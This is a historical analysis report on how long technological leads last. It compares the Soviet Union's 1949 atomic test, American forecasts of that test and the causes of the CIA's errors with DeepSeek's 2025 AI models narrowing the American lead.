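# The 1949 Soviet bomb test and DeepSeek as surprises about how long a lead lasts

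## What happened in 1949 and 2025, and what is a technological lead?

A technological lead is the time by which one country reaches a stated capability before another does. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union exploded its own in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years. Most of the American officials and scientists who had made forecasts had expected a longer lead. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, similarly surprised many Americans by publishing an artificial intelligence (AI) model that came close to the best American ones.

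Governments act on guesses about how long such leads will last, even if they never write them down. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin lists diplomacy, military deployments and demobilisation among the American choices after 1945 that depended on how long the atomic monopoly would last. Export controls (American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China) rest on a similar guess today, and so do arguments about whether American AI companies have enough of a lead to slow down. This report asks what someone who plans on a lead should learn from two cases in which it proved shorter than many expected. The cases don't show that leads are always short, because both are famous for having been surprises. By contrast, Gordin mentions that American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964.

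### The chronology

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme, with British and Canadian partners, to build an atomic bomb. On 16 July 1945, its scientists set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in a test they called Trinity. OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, gives the yield as 21 kilotons, the energy of 21,000 tons of TNT. The US Army Air Forces dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Historians usually use the term "atomic monopoly" for the years when only the United States had atomic bombs, and Gordin counts them from Trinity.

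The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. Soviet designers called the device RDS-1, and American intelligence named it Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. It was a plutonium bomb modelled roughly on the one dropped on Nagasaki, and it yielded about 22 kilotons. The Soviet Union had therefore very nearly matched the first American test, a little over 49 months later.

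Moscow did not announce the test. William Burr (2009), who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive in Washington, describes how the Americans detected it. On 3 September a weather-reconnaissance aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying special filters, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. The Air Force's detection network had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. This time further flights collected more samples, British aircraft picked up debris north of Scotland, and chemists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, concluded that the fission products were probably no more than a month old. The director of the CIA gave President Truman a cautious first report on 9 September, as Burr recounts elsewhere, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

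In a statement of only a few paragraphs, reproduced in full by the Truman Library (1949), Truman played the news down. He said that his government had always taken into account the "eventual development of this new force by other nations". This claim had some basis, since in November 1945 he had signed a declaration that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. But the word "eventual" left the date open, and Americans had disagreed about the date, with forecasts ranging from two years to never.

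DeepSeek publicly released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, on 20 January 2025. Both were open-weight models, so anyone could download their trained parameters and run them. Even so, the alarm came late. Technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, a week after R1 appeared and about a month after V3. Huw Roberts, in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, puts the one-day loss in American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

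The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", and others adopted the label. Sputnik 1, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, was the first artificial satellite. Christiaan Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, went further, writing that China might be about to overtake the United States. Roberts thinks the label fits badly, because in a real Sputnik moment a rival would surpass American capabilities, and he saw little sign of that in DeepSeek's models.

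The 1949 Soviet bomb test is a closer comparison to DeepSeek than Sputnik is when the question is how long a lead lasts. Sputnik, launched in 1957, was the first artificial satellite, so there was no American lead to run out. In 1949 the Soviet Union matched something the United States had already done, and in January 2025 DeepSeek came close to doing the same, both sooner than many Americans expected.

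The comparison has limits. A nuclear explosion either happens or does not, but how close R1 came to American models depends on which tests one uses. Several American companies were also already competing to build models of this kind, so DeepSeek did not break a monopoly as the Soviet test had.

### What a bomb and a frontier model require

How long a follower takes depends on what it has to assemble. For an atomic bomb, the hard part is fissile material, whose nuclei split when struck by slow neutrons and release more neutrons, allowing a chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, while weapons-grade material is typically 90 percent or more. Raising that share, known as enrichment, means separating two forms of the same element that behave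 almost identically. The alternative is to irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. This separation is easier in principle because plutonium is a different element, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding. A programme also needs a bomb design. The Hiroshima bomb drove two pieces of enriched uranium together, as in a gun barrel. The Nagasaki bomb used a harder design, tested at Trinity, that squeezed a sphere of plutonium from all sides at once.

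Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time. Of this, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, $390 million to the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and $74 million to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that engineers at Oak Ridge pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel. Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80 percent of the money paid for plants to produce fissile material and 4 percent for Los Alamos, and he argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be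 no atomic bomb". Later countries would not necessarily face the same costs, since one that knew which enrichment method worked would have less reason to pursue all three.

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date, needs chips, data, methods and skilled people. To train a language model, engineers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, running for weeks or months. Developers have long planned around scaling laws, which Roberts summarises as the rule that performance improves with the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Better methods can make up for some missing computing power. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's H800 chips, which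 it bought before American export controls covered them in October 2023. Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the AI company Perplexity, told CNBC that DeepSeek had halved its computing needs by storing numbers in a more compact format, as Hetzner reported. Still, Roberts notes that DeepSeek's founder named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge, and that the widely quoted cost of training V3 left out hardware, labour and experiments. Of the four inputs, chips most resemble fissile material because they are physical and expensive, and few factories can make the best ones.

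### A lead in what?

A follower is the country or company that is trying to reach what the leader has already done. If the leader reaches capability *c* on one date and the follower reaches it on a later one, the lead in *c* is simply the difference:

lead in *c* = (date the follower reaches *c*) − (date the leader reached *c*)

Someone making plans in the middle of this interval needs a different number, the remaining lead, which is the time still to run from the date of a forecast until the follower arrives:

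remaining lead = (date the follower reaches *c*) − (date of the forecast)

By 1 January 1948, the United States had led in testing an atomic bomb for more than 29 months. The lead would last another 20 months, though nobody in Washington could have known that. The two numbers are easy to confuse. "Five years" ends in 1950 if counted from Hiroshima, but in 1953 if counted from the beginning of 1948. Gordin finds that people used the phrase constantly through the late 1940s, often without giving a starting point.

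Neither number means anything until *c* is defined. Gordin points out that a forecast of when the Soviet Union would "have the bomb" could refer to the basic knowledge of how to make one, a working reactor, a production line for fissile material, a first test, a sizable stockpile, or an aircraft that could carry the weapon to an American city. These milestones are years apart. The table below lists a few that can be dated. Its warhead counts come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a compilation by CNDP, an Indian disarmament campaign, which does not give sources for its numbers. Scott Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* has the same American figures up to 1950.

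| Stated capability | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test explosion | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Atomic bomb dropped from an aircraft | 6 August 1945 | 18 October 1951 | 74 months |
| Stockpile of 100 warheads | 1948 | 1953 | about 5 years |
| Stockpile of 1,000 warheads | 1952 | 1959 | about 7 years |

The stockpile rows are accurate to within about a year at best. Another published series gives 299 American warheads in 1950, where this one gives 369. The Soviet figures are no more certain. The table shows 25 warheads in 1951, while Burr writes of only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of that year and production in quantity from 1953. Still, the differences between the rows are too large to be counting errors. An American general who worried in 1946 about a Soviet atomic attack had more time than the 49 months in the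 first row, because a single device on a test tower could not threaten a city. A diplomat who hoped to bargain before the Soviets had any bomb had only what remained of those 49 months.

It is harder to date when a follower catches up in AI, because no single event like a bomb test marks the day. Researchers give models the same tests and compare their scores over time. The capability lag is the number of months after the leader at which a follower's best model reaches the same measured level. For example, if the best American model scores 60 on a test in January and a newer one scores 70 in June, and the best Chinese model reaches 60 in August, the capability lag at level 60 is seven months. The lag at level 70 is still unknown in August, but it will be at least two months. A measured lag therefore describes a level that the leader has already passed, and anyone who says in August that China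 is "seven months behind" is assuming that the lag at level 70 will also be seven months.

The choice of test matters as much for AI as the choice between a first explosion and a stockpile does for nuclear weapons, because a follower may be close in mathematics but well behind on long software projects. Leads are also usually measured by the dates on which companies release their models, so a leader that keeps its best model in-house for half a year will look less far ahead than it is.

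The Soviet test of 1949 also ended the atomic monopoly permanently, whereas an AI developer can match last year's American models every year and still be a year behind. The leading country in AI has a separate lead at each level of capability. The lead at the newest level usually matters most to planners, but it is the one nobody has been able to measure yet.

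## How long did Americans expect the atomic monopoly to last?

Most American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb put it too late. In 1945, before the intelligence agencies had issued any estimate, senior officials' predictions ranged from three years to twenty. From October 1946 the government's analysts expected a bomb in the early 1950s, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, almost four years after the actual test in August 1949.

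### Forecasts made before Trinity

One of the earliest and closest forecasts came from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, more than nine months before the Trinity test. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they noted in a memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 30 September 1944 that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. Counted from the memorandum, that meant between September 1947 and September 1948, about one to two years before the Soviet test. If the count starts with the first American bomb, the range becomes July 1948 to July 1949, ending six weeks before the Soviet test.

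Bush and Conant were arguing for international control of atomic energy, and the prospect of a short monopoly strengthened their case. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) cites two historians who think President Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly had worried Bush and Conant. The two men wrote to persuade senior officials that no such monopoly was possible. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal on to Roosevelt.

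Stimson was vaguer when he briefed President Truman on the bomb in April 1945. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay alone in it indefinitely. The following month he set up the Interim Committee, a group of top officials, to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members met industrialists on 1 June and came away more convinced that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in facilities for making bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, meanwhile argued that the Soviets would need twenty years.

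### The record

The table below compares the main forecasts with the date of the Soviet test. Gordin collected most of the individuals' forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, traces the estimates of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) and gives the date that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected. Where a forecaster gave only a number of years, the table counts from the day of the forecast. "Late" means that the forecaster expected the bomb later than it came.

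| Date of forecast | Forecaster | What exactly the forecaster predicted | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Soviet development of a bomb | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years early |
| September 1945 | Groves | Soviet solution of the scientific and industrial problems, at a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 years late |
| October 1945 | Groves | Another great power repeating the American work | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
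| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | A Soviet bomb | 1951 | 2 years late |
| November 1945 | Groves | A bomb built by another country in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 years late |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | Soviet mastery of "this atom science" | 1947 | almost 2 years early |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | A bomb built by any of several countries | about 1951 | about 2 years late |
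| April 1946 | Vandenberg | End of the American "secret" | no later than 1951 | none, since he gave only a limit |
| October 1946 | ORE | A Soviet bomb developed "to the stage of production" | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
| December 1947 | ORE | A Soviet bomb | doubtful before 1953 | more than 3 years late |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | A Soviet bomb | not "for a long time to come" | no date to compare |
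| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | A Soviet bomb | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | from almost 3 to more than 20 years late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Completion of the first Soviet bomb | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months late; 3 years 10 months late |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | A Soviet bomb | about the end of 1952 | 3 years late |
| Late 1940s | British Joint Intelligence Committee | A Soviet bomb | January 1951 | 1 year 4 months late |
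| 24 August 1949 | ORE | As in July 1948 | As in July 1948 | As in July 1948 |

Groves gave his three forecasts within about nine weeks. In September 1945 he told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. It is unclear whether the five years included the three. If they did, he was allowing for a Soviet bomb by September 1950, about a year after the real one, and if not, by 1953.

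His two answers to Congress were closer than they appear. In October he told a House committee that another country would need five to twenty years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it disregarded security. In November, according to the transcript published by the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), he split that range in two. A country working in complete secrecy would need fifteen to twenty years, while one working openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, would need five to seven. The Soviet project was secret, so he should be judged by the longer range. He had not considered a country that worked in secret and got American help anyway, as the Soviet Union did through its spies.

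The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked Groves whether his figures were a guess. Groves agreed that they were, but said nobody had a better basis for guessing how long the American work had taken. He added that his estimate of twenty years might be too low, and that it might take forty or fifty. Many people who knew some of these countries had told him that those countries could never build a bomb.

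McMahon also reminded Groves that scientists from the project had different estimates, and the entries for Szilard, Bethe and Seitz show that some did. But Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, both still thought in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was years away. When investigators read Oppenheimer's forecast back to him in 1954, he called it "a bad guess."

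Gordin concludes that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly, and that the shorter, less informed guesses were more accurate. This pattern fits Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer well, but not Bush and Conant, whom Gordin leaves out of his account. Bush was perhaps Roosevelt's closest adviser on the bomb, yet he and Conant gave a shorter estimate than almost anyone else.

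The armed services also disagreed. According to Gordin, the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured a short estimate, while the Navy, which may have feared that the bomb would make it obsolete, favoured a long one. He gives no date for either estimate. By July 1948, Air Force intelligence had agreed to the CIA's date of mid-1953, so there is little reason to think the Air Force as a whole foresaw the 1949 test.

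### The CIA's estimates

ORE was responsible for the government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. It gave its first estimate on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a short report on several Soviet weapons programmes. The analysts expected the Soviets to bring a bomb to production between 1950 and 1953 and thought they could have a stockpile by 1956. They also warned that any estimate of Soviet weapons production over the next ten years was "at best educated guesswork".

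In June 1947 the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb, assuming the Soviets would work as fast from then on as the Americans had. That December they wrote that a bomb before 1951 was almost certainly impossible, that one before 1953 was doubtful, and that they could not estimate a probable date. In July 1948 the CIA's director told Truman, in the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The intelligence offices of the State Department and the Army agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American atomic work. ORE circulated the same estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

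Steury writes that the successive projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the analysts gave a range of several years without favoring any part of it. By July 1948 they had picked a date near the end of that range.

The CIA's "earliest" date was also wrong, which is arguably the more serious failure. Forecasters expect to miss a most probable date by some margin, but the event shouldn't happen before the earliest date. The director told Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets had completed a bomb, and they tested one about ten months before that. Every earliest date that ORE gave between 1946 and 1949 fell after the test, although the 1946 and June 1947 estimates were off by only about four months.

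The forecast of Soviet stockpiles was also too low. In July 1948 the CIA expected the Soviets to have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if they completed the first in 1953, and at most 50 if they completed it in 1950. By CNDP's count, the Soviets already had 100 in 1953.

### How large was the error?

The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb implied a monopoly of about 95 months, measured from Trinity. The monopoly lasted 49 months, so the CIA overestimated it by a factor of about two. Houghton (2013) is referring to this comparison when he writes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, that the Soviets took half the predicted time.

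But the factor of two makes the forecast look better than it was, because it includes the 36 or so months of the monopoly that had already passed by July 1948. The CIA's date implied a remaining lead of about 60 months. The true figure was about 14, so the estimate was too long by a factor of more than four.

Both ratios come from the same error of 46 months, the time between the actual test and mid-1953. They are related by a simple formula:

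forecast remaining lead ÷ actual remaining lead = 1 + (error ÷ actual remaining lead)

A forecast date that was 46 months too late would have overstated the remaining lead by a factor of about 1.9 at Trinity, when 49 months were left, and about 4.3 in July 1948, when 14 months were left. The factor grows each month that a forecaster keeps the same date, because the error stays constant while the time left shrinks. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA's forecast date still implied another 46 months of monopoly.

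The ratio on that last day is in the hundreds, but it is a poor measure of the analysts' skill, because any fixed date that is too late produces a huge ratio just before the event. The ratio for July 1948 is more useful, because people making plans then still had more than a year before the test.

### What "five years" referred to

Comparing all these forecasts with one test date is slightly unfair, because the forecasters did not all predict the same thing. Few of them said clearly which milestone on the way to a usable arsenal they meant, which Gordin calls the problem of specification.

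Groves testified that other countries could catch up on the "fundamental" science in about two years. McMahon objected that the American government had already published the fundamental science in the Smyth Report, a general account of the project released in August 1945. Groves replied that fundamental science in that sense had been known since 1939. He meant that a country would need two years before it could start developing the actual plants. Without McMahon's objection, a listener could easily have thought that a country would be much closer to a bomb after those two years.

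Whether ORE was right also depends on its wording. In October 1946 its analysts wrote of a bomb developed "to the stage of production". If they meant production in quantity, they may have been right, since William Burr dates that stage of the Soviet programme to 1953. The July 1948 estimate can't be read that way, because it explicitly concerned the completion of a first bomb. Groves's November 1945 estimate looks too late even on a generous reading. He was estimating when another country would reach the position the United States then held, and his earliest date, assuming secrecy, was 1960. The Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads by 1959, if the CNDP compilation is right.

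Groves told the senators that the United States could stay ahead of other nations "for all time to come", provided both sides kept the same rules on secrecy. He meant that it could make more bombs and make them more cheaply. But he also said that being a few steps ahead would do no good if the other country was close behind and had enough bombs of its own. On that view, the United States could stay ahead permanently and still lose most of the safety its lead provided.

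Vague forecasts also made people overconfident. Gordin argues that when many well-informed people all said "five years" or "five to ten", the agreement was reassuring, even though they had reached the number through different and sometimes contradictory reasoning. Over time, "five years" also came to mean five years from the time of speaking.

The CIA's estimates partly support this. In October 1946 ORE gave a range rather than a most likely date, and the midpoint was the beginning of 1952, a little over five years away. In July 1948, some 20 months later, its most probable date was mid-1953, still five years away. The CIA then kept that date, so by August 1949 it was just under four years away.

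### Did officials expect a decade or more?

Some Americans, mainly in 1945, expected the atomic monopoly to last a decade or more. The clearest case is Groves, who knew more about what it took to build a bomb than any other official. Others thought a decade was possible but didn't predict it. The Interim Committee's range ended at ten years. According to the State Department's published record of an October 1945 meeting with Secretary of State James Byrnes, one participant said the scientists all agreed that the secret of building the bomb would last only five to fifteen years.

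"A decade or more" is wrong as a description of the official estimates from October 1946 onward. The latest year ORE named for a first Soviet bomb was 1953, eight years after Trinity and at most seven years after any of its estimates. In December 1947 it did leave the date open, calling a bomb before 1953 doubtful without giving a latest date.

The CIA treated mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and thought mid-1950 was just possible, while Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had all pointed to about 1951. Houghton's claim that intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and political leaders agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date is therefore too strong. Houghton also writes that American scientific and intelligence leaders assumed they had "years, perhaps even decades" to build an effective system for watching the Soviet programme. That may well describe how little urgency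 they felt, but in August 1949 anyone relying on the CIA's most probable date would have expected the monopoly to last another three years and ten months.

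## Why were the American estimates wrong?

The CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb were wrong mainly because its analysts underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain and trusted that figure over better evidence. They also dated the first Soviet reactor too late and expected Soviet engineers to work at less than half the American pace. The Soviet project drew on information stolen from the Manhattan Project, uranium captured in Germany, and labour that Stalin could take from the rest of the economy.

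### How the analysts reached their dates

ORE's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Steury writes that they first hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon ended that hope. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union either. Bukharin (2004) writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* that the main atomic sites stood deep in forests and did not appear on maps.

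The analysts therefore worked from things they thought they could measure. They used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviets could mine, then how many reactors it could fuel and how many bombs those reactors could supply. To predict when the first bomb would be ready, they assumed that Soviet engineers would go through the same stages as the Americans had, at the same speed or more slowly.

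In June 1947, ORE's analysts thought the Soviets had at most a small test reactor, like the one Enrico Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Trinity test came about 31 months after Fermi's reactor started. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, ORE's earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

The American estimates used reasonable arithmetic but the wrong starting date. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on them, writes in his memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet reactor began a self-sustaining chain reaction on Christmas Day 1946. The table applies the American interval to each starting date.

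| Starting date for the first Soviet reactor | First bomb at the American pace |
|---|---|
| June 1947, the assumption in that month's estimate | January 1950 |
| Mid- to late 1947, the assumption in 1948 and 1949 | early to mid-1950 |
| 25 December 1946, the true date | early August 1949 |

Most of the error in the CIA's "earliest" date came from misdating one reactor. Counted from that reactor's true date, the American timetable gives a date three weeks before the Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, since spies and captured materials sped the Soviets up while war damage and poor ore slowed them down. Still, Steury's judgment that American experience offered no valid timeline seems too harsh.

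The "most probable" date of mid-1953 needs a different explanation. It was almost six years after the analysts thought the reactor had started, which gave the Soviets about twice as long as the Americans had taken. Steury attributes this mostly to a belief that the Soviets were short of uranium and equipment because Western governments had cut off trade in both.

Steury writes that equipment restrictions under COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls, began in April 1946, but those governments did not set up COCOM until 1949. The mistake probably comes from Lowenhaupt, who puts the name in quotation marks when he writes that American officials added vacuum pumps to the "COCOM" list in April 1946. He was evidently describing an American control. It blocked a Soviet order in New York, but Lowenhaupt doubted that such measures had slowed the Soviet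 programme much. His earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes Soviet buyers who came to New York from late 1946 and bought about $3 million worth of goods, apparently for the atomic programme. In March 1948, ORE's analysts were still assuming that the controls worked.

American intelligence was also watching for the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually either very pure graphite or heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one. The Americans had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. A covering note from the State Department (1949) to the estimate of 1 July that year gave mid-1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone. The note's writer had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, though he did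 not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that the project had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

### The hold on the world's uranium

The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American organisation, bought up uranium ore outside the United States. Gordin writes that it controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the American and British share of high-grade ore at about 90 percent by the end of the war. Steury defines high-grade ore as at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

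This gave anyone who knew about the Trust a strong reason to expect a long monopoly. Soviet physicists could rediscover or steal the science, but they could not build a bomb without uranium. If they used their own poor ore, they would have to mine far more rock. Producing a ton of metal from ore that is 1 percent uranium takes at least fifty times as much rock as producing it from ore that is 50 percent uranium.

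The estimates relied on known uranium deposits. Before the war, industry used uranium mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. When governments began to search, they found that it was fairly plentiful, and Ord concludes that low-grade ore was too abundant for anyone to control the supply in the long run. Using that ore meant digging fifty times as much rock, which mostly required more labour. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners working in uranium mines and elsewhere.

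By 1946, the Soviets were mining usable uranium deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Steury takes this from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Charles Ziegler. He also cites the article as evidence that scientists at the time commonly saw the lack of rich ore as a principal Soviet handicap. On this account, the analysts made an honest mistake about geology. Steury rejects former Soviet spy chief Pavel Sudoplatov's claim that Soviet deception had misled them.

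Even the analysts' own low uranium figures did not justify a date as late as 1953. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which would contain more than 430 tons of uranium. According to Ord, the American plutonium programme had used about 500 tonnes and produced several bombs. A shortage on this scale might keep the Soviet arsenal small, but the Soviets already had most of the uranium the Americans had needed to get started.

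### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946, a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in Berlin that the town's former I. G. Farben plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and was sending it east. The engineer believed that calcium slowed neutrons in an atomic reaction, but Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew that it was really used to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal. The Auer Company, a German firm, had used it that way during the war, and Nikolaus Riehl, the chemist who led its team, now worked for the Soviets.

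By mid-January 1947, American intelligence had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month of calcium so pure that the plant had to distil it. American companies made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Investigators looked for innocent explanations and found that German radio tube makers had used about five tons a month during the war, but it was less pure. Making uranium for reactors did require very pure calcium, because even traces of an element such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction.

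In 1947 a source inside the works also brought out papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July for Elektrostal, the town east of Moscow where Riehl's group made uranium metal. An American laboratory analysed samples and found them pure enough for a reactor.

Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. Designs that engineers at Bitterfeld drew up for similar plants in the Soviet Union implied nearly the same capacity, 50 to 60 tons. Neither figure measures actual Soviet production, but a country would hardly build on this scale unless it expected to have the ore. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have run out of uranium in less than four years if the analysts' estimate of their supply had been right.

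In their June 1947 estimate, the analysts noted that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that the estimated ore could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt recalled that they had not considered that Soviet planners might know what they were doing and that the American ore figures might be too low, an oversight he called "hubris".

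Burr says ORE failed to consider the calcium reports. Lowenhaupt's account suggests a worse failure, in which the analysts considered the reports, interpreted them correctly, and then overruled them. A month after the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to the agency's director about estimates of Soviet ore that rested entirely on geological reasoning. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have trusted survey data more than reports from secret sources. If so, they misjudged which evidence was more reliable, because the case for Bitterfeld included shipping papers and laboratory results, while the surveys covered a metal that few people had ever prospected for.

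In mid-1949, the estimates based on calcium and on ore still disagreed. The stockpile of distilled calcium was enough to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320. The analysts assumed a single 250-megawatt reactor instead of two.

Even if the analysts had trusted the calcium order, it would not have been enough to give them the right date. It revealed the scale of Soviet plans, which were ahead of what the Soviets had built. The CIA learned in 1956 that the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts. The purity requirements were a better clue to timing. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced their theoretical limits on impurities with more realistic ones, and Lowenhaupt later understood that they could do this because their first reactor was already running. At the time, the analysts attributed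 the change to a smaller preliminary experiment, which put them about six months behind. They also failed to see that the strictness of the new limits suggested a graphite reactor, since a heavy-water reactor could have tolerated many more impurities.

British and American officers took the calcium seriously enough to plan to sabotage it. In 1948 they proposed that a British agent at Bitterfeld add to it a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. The Americans supplied the boron, but the plant then stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent refused to carry out the plan because he feared discovery.

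### What the Soviets got from spies, publications and Germany

ORE made no allowance for Soviet espionage because its analysts thought that the Soviets' lack of rich uranium ore cancelled out any advantage from stolen secrets. According to Steury, CIA analysts still believed in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on it.

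Burr, citing Holloway, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves. The spying probably helped them mainly in choosing what to work on. Through espionage, Stalin and his circle also knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project before Trinity, but they still saw no reason to hurry their own.

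If Holloway's figure is right, a Soviet project without spies would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had forecast, but about two to three years before the date the CIA considered most probable. Espionage would therefore explain at most about half of the agency's 46-month error. It might explain less, because a bomb design saves little time if the plutonium is not ready, and making plutonium takes a working reactor and enough uranium to fuel it.

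The analysts also discounted German expertise, though their critics have exaggerated this mistake. Steury argues that they should have known better, wrongly claiming that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime project, had been "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. Lowenhaupt wrote that the Germans were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, a stage the Americans had reached 31 months before Trinity. According to Houghton's dissertation, American intelligence had learned in 1944 that the German programme was far behind. Ord adds that the Germans seem never to have considered a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would have worked.

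Well over a hundred German technicians worked in the Soviet programme, in groups led by a few good scientists. Riehl's group probably contributed most to the first bomb, and the Soviet government gave him a Stalin Prize after the test. Other groups worked on uranium isotope separation and heavy water, neither of which the first bomb used, because its plutonium came from a graphite reactor. The uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany may have helped more than any of the scientists. Ord reports that Kurchatov estimated it brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. We can't add that year to the time saved by espionage, because both may have shortened the same stages of the work.

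The Soviet gain from the Smyth Report and from Hiroshima is harder to estimate. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and Steury calls that certainty an "incalculable advantage". The American project gives some idea of its value. Before Washington fully committed itself, the project worked for three years with little money under a poorly run committee. In the next three years, the government spent more than a hundred times as much. After August 1945, nobody had to persuade Stalin that the money would produce a weapon.

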